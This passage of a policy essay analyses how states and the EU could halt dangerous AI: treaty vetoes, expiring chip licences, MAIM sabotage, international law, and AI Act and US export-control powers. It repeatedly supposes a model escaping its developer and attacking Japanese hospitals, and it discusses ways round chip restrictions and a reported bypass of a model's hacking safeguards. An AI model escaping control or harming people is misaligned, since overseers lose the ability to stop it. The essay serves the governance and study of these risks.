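China could refuse every American training run out of rivalry, but the United States could refuse every Chinese run in return. Brazil has no inspector, so it could not retaliate. A Brazilian hospital that wanted to train a large diagnostic model would need approval from both governments, unless the technical body had made an exception for medicine, which either government could veto. Article IV sets no deadline for the inspectors' answer, so either government could stop a run by not answering.

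The inspectors' veto applies only before training starts. Either power can apparently veto a later order to pause, so an inspector with doubts has good reason to refuse approval at the start.

### Chips that stop without a signature

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building the approval requirement into the chips. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the work. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that all data entering or leaving the chip would pass through. This processor could block any computation that broke its rules, such as a training run above a certain size. If someone tampered with the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys, and it could also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

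The rules would expire regularly. Every three months, for example, the owner would have to install an update cryptographically signed by the approving governments, or the chip would stop working. Petrie and colleagues explain that a stop signal would be unreliable, because the owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block the signal. If the owner blocked a renewal, however, their own chip would stop working. Refusing to renew permission is therefore the only reliable way to disable a chip remotely.

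If the Canadian company's servers ran on such chips and each needed a licence, the approving governments could let the licences lapse. The servers in Ireland, Malaysia and Brazil would then stop without police, troops or a local court order. However, if licences lasted three months and the attack on Japanese hospitals began at a random moment, the model would run for about another six weeks on average. Weekly licences would stop it sooner, but the governments would have to make 52 renewal decisions a year and could disagree over each one.

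### Who has to sign

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a basic design with two votes. New rules would need the signature of every member of a small group of major states or blocs. If the members could not agree, some fraction of them, such as a majority, could extend the old rules. If too few signed the extension, all the chips would lock down.

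Any one approver can block new rules, including a stricter limit on training, as in the Security Council. Aarne and Petrie accept that the most risk-tolerant approver would largely determine how much risk the system allows.

Withholding consent stops the AI when the vote is on extending the old rules. The figures below assume five approvers who judge as in the voting model, refuse to sign if they think the old rules are dangerous, and have not agreed on new rules.

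| Signatures needed to extend the old rules | Chips stop when the rules are dangerous | Chips stop when the rules are safe | Refusals needed to stop the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 33% | 0.001% | 5 |
| 3 of 5 | 94% | 0.9% | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 99.97% | 41% | 1 |

When stricter rules were needed, the same five approvers would adopt them only 33% of the time, since all five would have to sign. But a majority that wanted stricter rules could let the old ones lapse, which would give a lone objector a strong reason to compromise.

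False alarms would add up because the vote is repeated. If the approvers made a fresh decision every three months, a rule requiring all five signatures would stop harmless chips at least once in 88% of years, compared with 3.4% for a rule requiring three. In practice, governments would mostly repeat their previous decision, so both figures would be lower.

The alternative is to let "k of n" votes approve new rules, for example seven of ten. Some states could have more votes than others, and Aarne and Petrie think a large multinational company might bargain for a vote. A state would need four of the ten votes to block new rules by itself. If it had fewer, the others could slow down a type of chip it relied on, perhaps to make it share its technology. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to insist on a veto. A state that did not know whether it would end up leading or lagging might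 prefer a supermajority, which could restrain whichever state pulled ahead.

Licences for a single company's chips raise the same choice. If a signature from any one of several governments is enough, the governments can disable the chips only if they all refuse, so the company's home state can keep the chips running by signing. If every government must sign, any one of them can disable the chips by refusing.

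| | Two-inspector rule | Chips with expiring rules, basic design |
|---|---|---|
| Who votes | An American and a Chinese inspector | A small group of major states or blocs |
| Votes needed | Both | All for new rules; a fraction such as a majority to extend old ones |
| If there is no decision | The run may not start | The chips lock down or fall back on more restrictive rules |
| Who carries it out | The host state, with inspectors on site | The chips |
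| Time | Immediate; no deadline for approval | When the current rules expire, for example within three months |
| Possible targets | States and companies | States and companies that own such chips |

### Holding an industry hostage

If an extension needs every signature, one government can threaten to shut down every business that depends on the chips. Aarne and Petrie warn that it could extract excessive concessions this way. An approver would be most dangerous if it had found a way round the restrictions on its own chips, because it could then refuse to sign and switch off only everybody else's.

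Majority voting helps less in a small group, since any two of three approvers could make demands of the third. If a single signature can extend the rules, however, a government could agree to stricter rules and then secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. Chips can report which rules they are running, but the government could claim that some chips had been lost in transit.

Limiting the grounds for refusal might also help. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes that research institutions hold vetoes over military uses of their work, but only for predefined reasons and with a right of appeal. Governments could promise to observe similar limits, but the chips would still stop if a signature were missing, however bad the reason for withholding it.

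A more promising remedy is to limit what a refusal switches off. When their rules expired, the chips could revert to a baseline set of rules, which Aarne and Petrie compare to a bill of rights. Small clusters could still compute anything, and larger ones could run programs that the authorities had already signed as safe. A refusal could then stop research chips from training a new model while chips that run finished models kept working, so hospitals would keep the models they already had. Aarne and Petrie suggest that giving every major power a veto over research might then even be desirable, since the research could affect all of humanity.

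The baseline would be hard to get right, because nobody could reliably make owners install a corrected version. Its approvals also could not be revoked, so if the authorities had signed the Canadian company's model as safe before it attacked the hospitals, the baseline would let the model keep running. Aarne and Petrie doubt that the first generation of chips could include a baseline.

They also doubt that it would satisfy major states, which would probably not accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely. A lapse would harm the United States far more than it would harm an approver with no leading AI companies, so the approver least harmed would have the most bargaining power.

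### What the chips would miss

Ordinary chips would be unaffected. Aarne and Petrie would register existing chips and monitor the factories, but they expect some computing power to remain outside the scheme. Such computing power matters less for training a frontier model, which takes thousands of chips, than for running one that has escaped. A thief might need to compromise only one device to copy a model out of the scheme.

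The chips also cannot detect how people use the results. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a search for flaws in a computer system, where the chip cannot distinguish a user who wants to repair the flaws from one who wants to exploit them. The chips would probably not detect the attack on the Japanese hospitals, so governments would have to detect it themselves and refuse to renew the licence.

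The enclosures would have to withstand attacks by governments with years to prepare. Aarne and Petrie propose taking apart one in every thousand finished devices. If someone slipped a batch of 1,000 compromised devices into production, this would have only a 63% chance of catching any of them, so other checks would have to catch what it missed. A software flaw could be worse, because a state that found one might remove the restrictions on all its chips at once. It could then veto the update that repaired the flaw and become the only state not bound by the rules.

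### Getting states to agree, and the hardware in 2026

States would have to accept the chips before anyone could use a veto, and keep using them afterwards. Aarne and Petrie model two rival powers that can keep to an agreement or break it and race. Keeping to it is worth 1 to each. Winning the race is worth W, the race ends in catastrophe with probability c, and otherwise the first to break the agreement wins with probability p. Losing is worth nothing. Breaking the agreement pays if

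W × (1 − c) × p > 1.

If W is 1.5 and c is 10%, breaking the agreement is worthwhile only for a power with more than a 74% chance of winning. If W is 2, the threshold drops to 56%. The result therefore depends heavily on how much governments want to win, which nobody can measure.

When chips enforce an agreement's rules, cheating can become more rewarding, because the cheat's rival remains bound by them. Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement would probably be more stable if the chips only verified what each side was doing, as long as verification was enough to address the danger. But under such an agreement, approvers could not block a training run by withholding their signatures.

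The full design is not yet in use. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that secure mechanisms on chips were still two to five years away and knew of no significant progress since a 2024 study. The Chip Security Act, a much more modest measure that Congress is considering, aims to stop the smuggling of American chips to China. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), a House committee passed it 42–0 in March 2026, in a form that does not require companies to add location tracking or a remote off switch. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that periodic audits could satisfy the Act.

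Even tracking chips is contentious. The Semiconductor Industry Association called it "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia told him privately that it could be done, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Congress was still debating in early December whether to require trackers on some chips, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

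China would need a good reason to trust a lock on chips that American companies design. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports China's objections to the Chip Security Act and two related measures. Aarne and Petrie suggest giving each device two security processors, one from each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ.

The United States could also start without China. Petrie and colleagues imagine governments first using their export controls to require secure hardware in data centres abroad. Ireland, Malaysia and Brazil might accept an expiring licence if they could not buy the chips otherwise. But then only the United States would hold the veto, and it would have little reason to use it against an American company.

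## Sabotage between rival powers without any authorisation

The chip scheme and the treaty drafts depend on governments agreeing in advance, but Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) can begin without any agreement. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed it in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang then ran the AI data company Scale AI. They argue that if a state tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals will disable its project before it succeeds. Each power would therefore hold a veto in practice over the others' most ambitious projects.

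### From a bid for dominance to sabotage

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the argument and answers its critics. A state that alone possessed superintelligence might develop new weapons much faster than anyone else, and might even escape nuclear deterrence. If it lost control of the system, everyone else would be in danger too. Rivals such as Russia would not trust an American promise to use the system peacefully. A threatened state would therefore rather sabotage the project than wait. If the leading state expects this, it has a reason to give up the attempt or negotiate limits.

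The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, under which nuclear powers refrain from attacking because the victim could still retaliate. Under MAIM, a power sabotages its rival before the rival has attacked anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja compare such sabotage to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

Under MAIM there is no vote, and any one government can decide to sabotage a rival's AI project. If no government acts, the project continues. The state that acts uses its own intelligence services or armed forces, with no notice period or deadline. A project in the United States would probably belong to a company, but the attacker's aim would be to change American policy.

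MAIM can work only under four conditions. Rivals must be able to see each other's projects, mainly by spying at first and perhaps later through agreed inspections. They must also be able to sabotage those projects. Hendrycks and Khoja think they can, because the largest data centres are too big and hot to bury easily and most AI companies have weak security. Each side must know roughly what the other will not tolerate. Finally, the sabotage must not turn into a general war. The doctrine therefore starts with covert disruption, which gives the rival a chance to back down, and escalates through open cyberattacks to strikes on data centres and threats to other assets.

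Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the original paper does not make clear whether it predicts this behaviour or recommends it. The difference matters because some of the conditions are not yet in place. Most governments still regard training a model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an outrage.

### Where the line would be

The clearest limit Hendrycks and his co-authors propose is on an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement and build their own successors. A company that managed this might turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one.

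MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, argues that this line comes dangerously late. Some researchers think a recursion could go too fast for rivals to notice and respond. Automation also arrives gradually, as each model does a little more of the researchers' work, so a government could advance in small steps without giving its rivals an obvious moment to act. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign government knows less than they do.

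Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections, a recursion takes months or years to reach superintelligence. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But a grid failure would be obvious, while it is much harder to tell when a company's AI systems have gone from doing most of its research to doing all of it, so a vague line seems more dangerous for AI.

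More transparency would help, and Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand it. MIRI finds this circular, because a state would need inspections to know whether its rival had crossed the line, but could obtain them only by threatening to respond if the rival crossed it. The state could instead demand inspections by threatening assets unrelated to dangerous AI, but that comes close to blackmail. MIRI would rather draw the line at chip factories or large collections of chips, which outsiders can see long before anyone trains a superintelligence. Its treaty drafts take this approach.

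### Whether the threat would deter anyone

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argued in 2025 that a state loses its project whether it gives it up or a rival destroys it. If so, the state may as well carry on and hope that the sabotage fails.

A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) helps to show how serious this problem is. It describes a state considering a nuclear first strike, but also fits a state considering a bid for dominance. Let I be the cost of the project, q the probability that sabotage stops it, and D any further punishment that the state suffers if it is stopped. The bid pays if the value of dominance exceeds

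(I + q × D) / (1 − q).

Suppose the project costs 1 unit and sabotage works half the time. Without further punishment, the threat of sabotage deters only a state that values dominance at less than 2 units. A state that values it at 100 units will go ahead unless sabotage is at least 99% reliable or the punishment reaches 98 units.

MIRI doubts that sabotage would be nearly that reliable. Even the Stuxnet worm probably damaged only 11% of the centrifuges it might have reached, and developers can restart an interrupted training run from a saved copy. In the war games Abecassis had seen, which he describes as a limited sample, the United States and China sabotaged each other's projects and both carried on more slowly. If sabotage only causes delays, a state has to threaten heavy punishment instead, which is far more likely to start a war.

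Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money on protecting its project instead of on research. If sabotage was most likely during a recursion, the rival might choose a safer method. And if it ignored every warning, the others would at least know its intentions. These benefits are real but smaller than the veto that MAIM seemed to provide.

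### Hidden projects and false alarms

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips and data centres are poor guides to progress, because a better algorithm can matter as much and satellites cannot see it. DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025, although it came from a public company website. Foreign spies would also have to watch a dozen or more American laboratories, some with several sites.

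The United States might err by missing a new method and letting China win, or by attacking China for stockpiling chips that were meant for an ordinary cloud service. A government that fears being attacked by mistake also has a reason to attack first. Arnold describes a spiral in which each side knows that the other is thinking this way.

Even careful governments would eventually make a mistake. Suppose two powers each reassess the other's leading project every three months, and each assessment has a 1% chance of mistaking a harmless project for a bid for dominance. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in five years is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. Each additional state that can act alone raises the risk, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

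Hendrycks and Khoja reply that bad intelligence and sudden breakthroughs are dangers of the race, with or without MAIM. They argue that states would consider sabotage anyway, and that agreed limits and inspections would make it less impulsive. This is reasonable, but inspections need the rival's consent. In a crisis between governments that had agreed on nothing, MAIM would offer little beyond the threat of sabotage.

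### Escalation, and the alternatives of 2026

An attacker cannot be sure that its victim will respond in kind. Wildeford and Delaney note that under the American nuclear policy of 2018, a damaging enough cyberattack might have led to nuclear retaliation. China's leaders might then choose to risk American domination rather than nuclear war, so the United States could ignore their threats of sabotage. Sabotage would also take place amid existing disputes. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

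The danger grows if projects become harder to sabotage quietly. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that states could then threaten rivals only with missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation, so that milder sabotage remains possible.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends almost the opposite. He would have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI, while dispersing and protecting their data centres so that an attack would achieve little. He thinks neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He adds that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could prevent the strike. He calls this a veto over the rival's strategy. He and his RAND colleagues had earlier predicted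 a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience over winning the race or slowing it.

Two other papers consider how the United States might discourage sabotage. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the country commit to responses such as sanctions if another state attacks the US AI industry. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that rivals may start a preventive conflict because they fear for their survival, and examines ways to convince them that the United States would not use powerful AI to destroy them.

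Much of the disagreement is about how suddenly superintelligence would arrive, which a government cannot know in advance. Mazarr expects many small advances, spread unevenly across fields, so that no state could disarm the rest. In that case a rival has little reason to attack. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a recursion could create an overwhelming lead in a few months, promises of restraint will reassure nobody, and a well-protected project will look like preparation for conquest.

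### Self-defence

Sabotage of another state's project needs a legal justification if it would otherwise breach international law. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". On the strictest interpretation, the attack must have begun. Many governments also accept force against an imminent attack. The United States and Britain judge imminence partly by whether the victim is about to lose its last chance to act. In 2004, a UN panel accepted force against imminent attacks but concluded that a state facing a more distant threat should take its case to the Security Council.

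A training run would qualify only on a very broad interpretation. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1986 that a state may arm itself as heavily as it likes unless it has accepted limits. Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, criticises the law on force for largely ignoring how states prepare for war in peacetime.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence. The first treaty draft from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also claims that self-defence under Article 51 may require pre-emptive action against superintelligence. Rehman and his colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive".

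The best argument for this view, as for the strikes on Iran, is that the last chance to act may come before the weapon is finished. But the attacker would have to show that its rival intended to use the system against it, not merely that it could. The treaty's drafters have a different problem, because they expect superintelligence to kill everyone whatever its makers intend, which resembles a terrible accident more than an armed attack.

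An escaped system's actions are more likely to qualify as an armed attack, because the system may already be doing harm. Many governments compare the effects of a cyberattack with those of conventional weapons, so if the Canadian company's model killed hundreds of patients in Japanese hospitals, Japan could argue that an armed attack had occurred. It is less clear who the attacker would be. In a 2003 case about American strikes on Iranian oil platforms, the Court asked whether Iran had specifically intended to harm American ships. If the company had lost control of the model, perhaps nobody intended to harm Japan.

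Japan would also need a justification for using force in Ireland, Malaysia or Brazil. The United States and some other governments hold that a state may act against a private attacker on foreign territory if the host state is "unwilling or unable" to stop it. Others reject this doctrine. Even its supporters would normally expect Japan to ask Ireland to disconnect the servers first.

Article 51 also requires a state that acts in self-defence to report this to the Security Council immediately. A government could hardly do so while hiding its role, yet MAIM would start with covert sabotage, which Hendrycks and Khoja say can deter even if nobody knows who was responsible.

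### Necessity and countermeasures

A state can sometimes plead necessity for an act that would otherwise be unlawful, even if the state harmed by the act has done nothing wrong. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions in 2001. The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and must not seriously damage another state's essential interests. A state cannot use the plea if it contributed to the danger, or to excuse aggression.

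In 1967 Britain bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-registered tanker that had run aground off Cornwall, to burn its leaking oil. No government protested, but the ship was an abandoned wreck in international waters. An attack on a rival's data centre would hit a working facility in another country.

It would again be difficult to prove the danger of a training run. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's plea of necessity for abandoning a dam project. It accepted that a distant peril can be imminent if it is certain to occur, but not if it is merely possible. Somebody who is sure that superintelligence would cause human extinction could argue that a training run meets this test, but most governments are not sure. The United States and China would have a further problem if they were also racing to build superintelligence, because they would have contributed to the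 danger. A country outside the race, such as Brazil, might have a stronger plea, but it probably could not carry out the sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on self-defence rather than necessity.

The plea of necessity fits the case of an escaped system much better. Germany and the Netherlands accept that a state may plead necessity for cyber operations in an emergency, even if it does not know who is responsible. If the Irish authorities could not act in time, Japan might justify disconnecting the attacking servers remotely, as long as this did not also shut down Irish hospitals. It could not plead necessity for bombing the building.

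Countermeasures are normally unlawful acts, such as suspending a treaty obligation, that an injured state may use to make another state stop breaking international law. They must be proportionate and, where possible, reversible, and they must not involve force. Before acting, the injured state should normally demand that the other state stop, though it can skip some formalities in an emergency.

No treaty in force forbids training a superintelligence, so a rival's training run gives nobody a right to take countermeasures against it. A ban like the one in the MIRI drafts would give its members that right against each other, but a member would still need some other justification for firing missiles. The law is unsettled on whether a cyber operation that ruins a training run amounts to force.

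An escaped system might justify countermeasures against a state that had failed to control it. A private company's conduct does not normally count as its government's, but a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to harm another state. Japan considers this duty binding for cyber operations, while Britain doubts that it is law yet. In Japan's view, if Malaysia knew about the attack and refused to stop it, Japan could suspend some of its obligations to Malaysia or perhaps disrupt the servers without using force. Japan could not do the same to Ireland if the Irish government was doing its best to stop the attack.

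### What the option of acting alone does to a veto

A state that can act alone has more influence over a council, even if it never acts alone. Voeten (2001), in *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action*, modelled a superpower bargaining with states that hold vetoes. He found that its ability to act outside the Council, alone or with an ally, can secure agreements that the others would otherwise veto, though the superpower usually has to accept less than it wanted.

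Suppose the United States wants to stop a dangerous model in Malaysia, and China objects. Compared with doing nothing, a shutdown under UN inspectors is worth 6 to the United States and −3 to China. An American attack is worth 5 to the United States, because it costs more and damages relations with other countries, and −8 to China. China would veto the shutdown if the United States could not attack. But if China knows that the United States will attack after a veto, it does better to abstain and let the inspectors in. Game Theory 101's *Insincere Voting on the Security Council* explains in the same way why states let through resolutions they dislike.

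The American threat to attack has to be believable. In this example, China will veto the shutdown if it thinks the chance of an attack is below 37.5%. If China vetoes and the United States then attacks, both countries end up worse off than under the inspectors. Voeten finds that uncertainty about a superpower's willingness to act alone can lead to an intervention that every government would have preferred to avoid.

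The superpower also needs a reason to prefer the Council's approval. Thompson argues in *Coercion Through IOs* that a superpower working through a neutral body informs foreign governments and their citizens about its intentions and the likely consequences, which affects how much support it gets. Voeten (2005) similarly thinks, in *The Political Origins of the UN Security Council's Ability to Legitimize the Use of Force*, that people look to the Council more for political reassurance about how a war will turn out than for an independent verdict on whether it is right.

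Iraq shows that such a bargain can be reached and still fail. In November 2002, while the United States was threatening to invade, the Council, including France, Russia and China, voted unanimously to send weapons inspectors back after a four-year absence. The United States invaded anyway four months later. Veto holders have little reason to make concessions if they expect an attack regardless.

Under the second MIRI draft, a state's right to strike on its own would similarly weaken China's veto over inspecting a suspicious smelter. Protecting data centres, as Mazarr recommends, would make sabotage less likely to succeed and reduce the danger of a war started by mistake, but a government that no longer feared sabotage could veto inspections more freely. Japan could not credibly threaten an American or Chinese project, so it would gain little bargaining power either way unless an ally was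 willing to make the threat for it.

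## The European Commission's powers over a company's model

The European Commission, the European Union's executive, can require a company to take its AI model off the EU market, and no state can veto the decision. The Commission enforces the AI Act of 2024, and its enforcement powers over general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, began on 2 August 2026. Seven weeks earlier, the American government used export controls against two of Anthropic's models, and the company withdrew both worldwide the same day.

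### From an alert to a withdrawal

Suppose the Canadian company from the earlier example sells its model in the EU. The European Commission's procedure begins in Article 90 of the Act and continues in the articles after it.

1. A panel of 60 independent scientists can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that the model poses a concrete risk to the EU. The office must deal with the alert within two weeks.
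2. Under *Article 91*, the Commission can request documents and other information from the company.
3. Under *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate the model, after consulting a board on which every member state has a representative.
4. Under *Article 93*, the Commission can ask the company to correct a breach, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the company offers commitments of its own, the Commission can make them binding.
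5. If the company does not comply, *Article 101* allows a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.
6. The company can ask the Court of Justice of the European Union to review any of the Commission's decisions, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*. The court can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

The Commission does not have to take these steps in order. It can act without an alert. The Act requires an evaluation before some measures against systemic risk, but not before a withdrawal, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate".

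The member states' board cannot block any of this. The AI Office consults it before an evaluation and informs it of other measures, but the Commission decides. Its 27 members, one from each country, must not take instructions from their governments, and a decision needs 14 votes. If the model belonged to Mistral, the leading French developer, the French government would have no vote, and the French commissioner would have one of 27.

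However, the 27 commissioners would probably all rely on the AI Office's assessment, so their vote would be only slightly better at preventing mistakes than one person's decision.

The scientific panel could provide a second opinion. Its members may not work for an AI developer or have a contract with one, though the Commission appoints them. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) allows a third of the panel to ask the AI Office to obtain information from a company, but requires a majority of all members, or 31 votes, for an alert. Not voting therefore has the same effect as voting against an alert. If each expert recognised 80% of dangerous models but half of those who saw a danger failed to vote, the panel would send an alert for fewer than 5% of dangerous models. This would be less serious than in the test ban council, because the Commission can act without an alert.

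Evaluators can also see far more than chemical weapons inspectors, who may find the computers logged off. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) says that access may include the model's source code and weights, the infrastructure it runs on, and everything the developer's employees can use. The European Commission may also require the company to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do.

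Until August the Commission had to rely on companies to give it access to their models voluntarily. By May it had met Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model without getting access, whereas OpenAI had offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber without being asked, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

### How quickly a model could come off the market

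Article 94 of the Act normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond before the Commission takes a measure against it. If the panel sent an alert and the AI Office took its full two weeks, a withdrawal would take about four weeks, plus the time the panel spent deliberating.

In an emergency, the Commission could in principle act the same day, because the implementing regulation of July 2026 sets no minimum waiting period. The regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. The regulation has been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

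A company that receives such an order can challenge it in court, but the model stays off the market during the case unless a judge suspends the order. The same would be true under California's proposal. A fine takes longer, because the company first has at least 21 days to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings.

No court has settled how far the emergency power extends. To use it, the Commission must find that the company appears to have broken the AI Act, so a developer that had followed every rule might have a defence even if its model was dangerous. This defence would be weak for an escaped model, since developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce the risk of losing control of them. A company might have more success arguing that the Commission gave itself the power in an implementing regulation, because the Act's own articles on general-purpose models do not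 mention interim measures.

The Commission usually moves much more slowly. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, it calls informal dialogues with developers its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where these are not enough. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) uses the Commission's record under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, as a comparison. The Commission opened cases against several platforms within months of the law applying to them but imposed no fines in the first year. Its case against X, formerly Twitter, began in December 2023 and led to a fine two years later.

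Christoph also says that the unit overseeing the riskiest models is small and that the supply of qualified outside evaluators is even smaller. To issue an emergency order, the Commission needs someone who can tell within hours whether a report of danger is credible. It could have the legal power to act in a day but nobody able to advise it that fast.

### The first use of the powers

The AI Office made its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that week that the powers had not been used before, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The requests came shortly after security incidents at several leading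 AI laboratories.

One set of requests asked developers of advanced models about their security, their use of outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in the informal dialogues, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia.

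The documents' title, "Simple request for information", leaves it unclear whether companies had to answer. According to Mondaq, a company need not answer a simple request about certain AI systems that the office supervises. For general-purpose models, however, Article 91 states that the developer "shall supply" the information, and Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that does not. A developer would therefore take a considerable risk by ignoring the request.

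In September, a Commission spokesman said it was high time for developers to get their most advanced models under control, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Commission was also building secure environments in which to test models itself. By 11 October it was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, the news site Arab48 reported. A request from the Commission does not mean that a company has broken the law. Virkkunen said the EU had enough tools to deal with AI systems that had escaped control.

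### What a withdrawal would leave running

The Commission's power covers only the EU market. According to Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, the Act defines making a model available as supplying it commercially for distribution or use in the EU. The Canadian company could comply by cutting off its European customers while its servers in Malaysia and Brazil kept attacking Japanese hospitals. Even the servers in Ireland might keep running, because an attack on a hospital in Japan is not obviously a supply to the European market. The Irish authorities would have to deal with those servers under Irish law.

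The Commission also has little power over training. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development and prototyping before release, as gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models* (2024) explains. Developers must tell the Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models, and Virkkunen says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. But a notification gives the Commission no clear right to halt a training run in California. Nor can the Commission withdraw a model that has not been put on the European market, which may be the case for a model that escapes during testing.

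The Commission can tell the developer of an open-weight model to stop distributing the files, but it cannot retrieve copies already downloaded. Developers of the riskiest models have to follow the safety rules even if they publish the weights. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 do not have to comply until 2 August 2027, according to EUbusiness.

The Commission also depends on the company to carry out a withdrawal. If a developer earns a fifth of its turnover in the EU, the largest possible fine, 3% of worldwide turnover, would equal about 55 days of its European revenue. A developer that ignored the Commission for a year might still earn more in the EU than it lost to the fine, although the Commission could fine it again and many European customers would leave.

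A foreign government has no vote in the Commission but can put pressure on it. President Trump threatened tariffs in September 2025 after the Commission fined Google. The threat did not give the United States an informal veto, since etailment reports that the Commission fined Google a further €890 million in July 2026. The Commission would find such pressure harder to resist if it were withdrawing an American company's most valuable model, particularly if European firms relied on it.

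### The home state's power

A company's home government can go further than the Commission, as the United States did in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export control directive on 12 June ordering it to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

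Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers because it saw no other way to be sure of complying with the directive. The directive itself did not order a shutdown for everyone, as CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes. The Commerce Department later lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July, 19 days after the directive, according to Stanciuc's (2026) *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

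The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass the safeguards meant to stop people from using Fable 5 for hacking. After examining a demonstration, it said that the method had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other companies' public models could also find. If so, the order was a false alarm, but this account comes from Anthropic, which lost business because of the order. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute and based on technical facts.

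| | European Commission | US government, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | 27 commissioners | The executive branch |
| Votes needed | 14 | None |
| If there is no decision | The model stays on the market | The model stays on the market |
| Who carries it out | The company | The company |
| Time | No minimum in an emergency; about four weeks after an alert | The same day |
| Possible targets | Companies that supply models in the EU, wherever they are based | Companies subject to American law |
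| Where the model becomes unavailable | The EU | In law, to foreigners everywhere; in practice, to all customers |

Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Anthropic's statement mentions only "national security authorities". The likely legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad or shares it with foreigners in the United States. The law exempts such decisions from the usual court review of government agencies, so a company has much less chance of overturning a mistaken order than in the EU.

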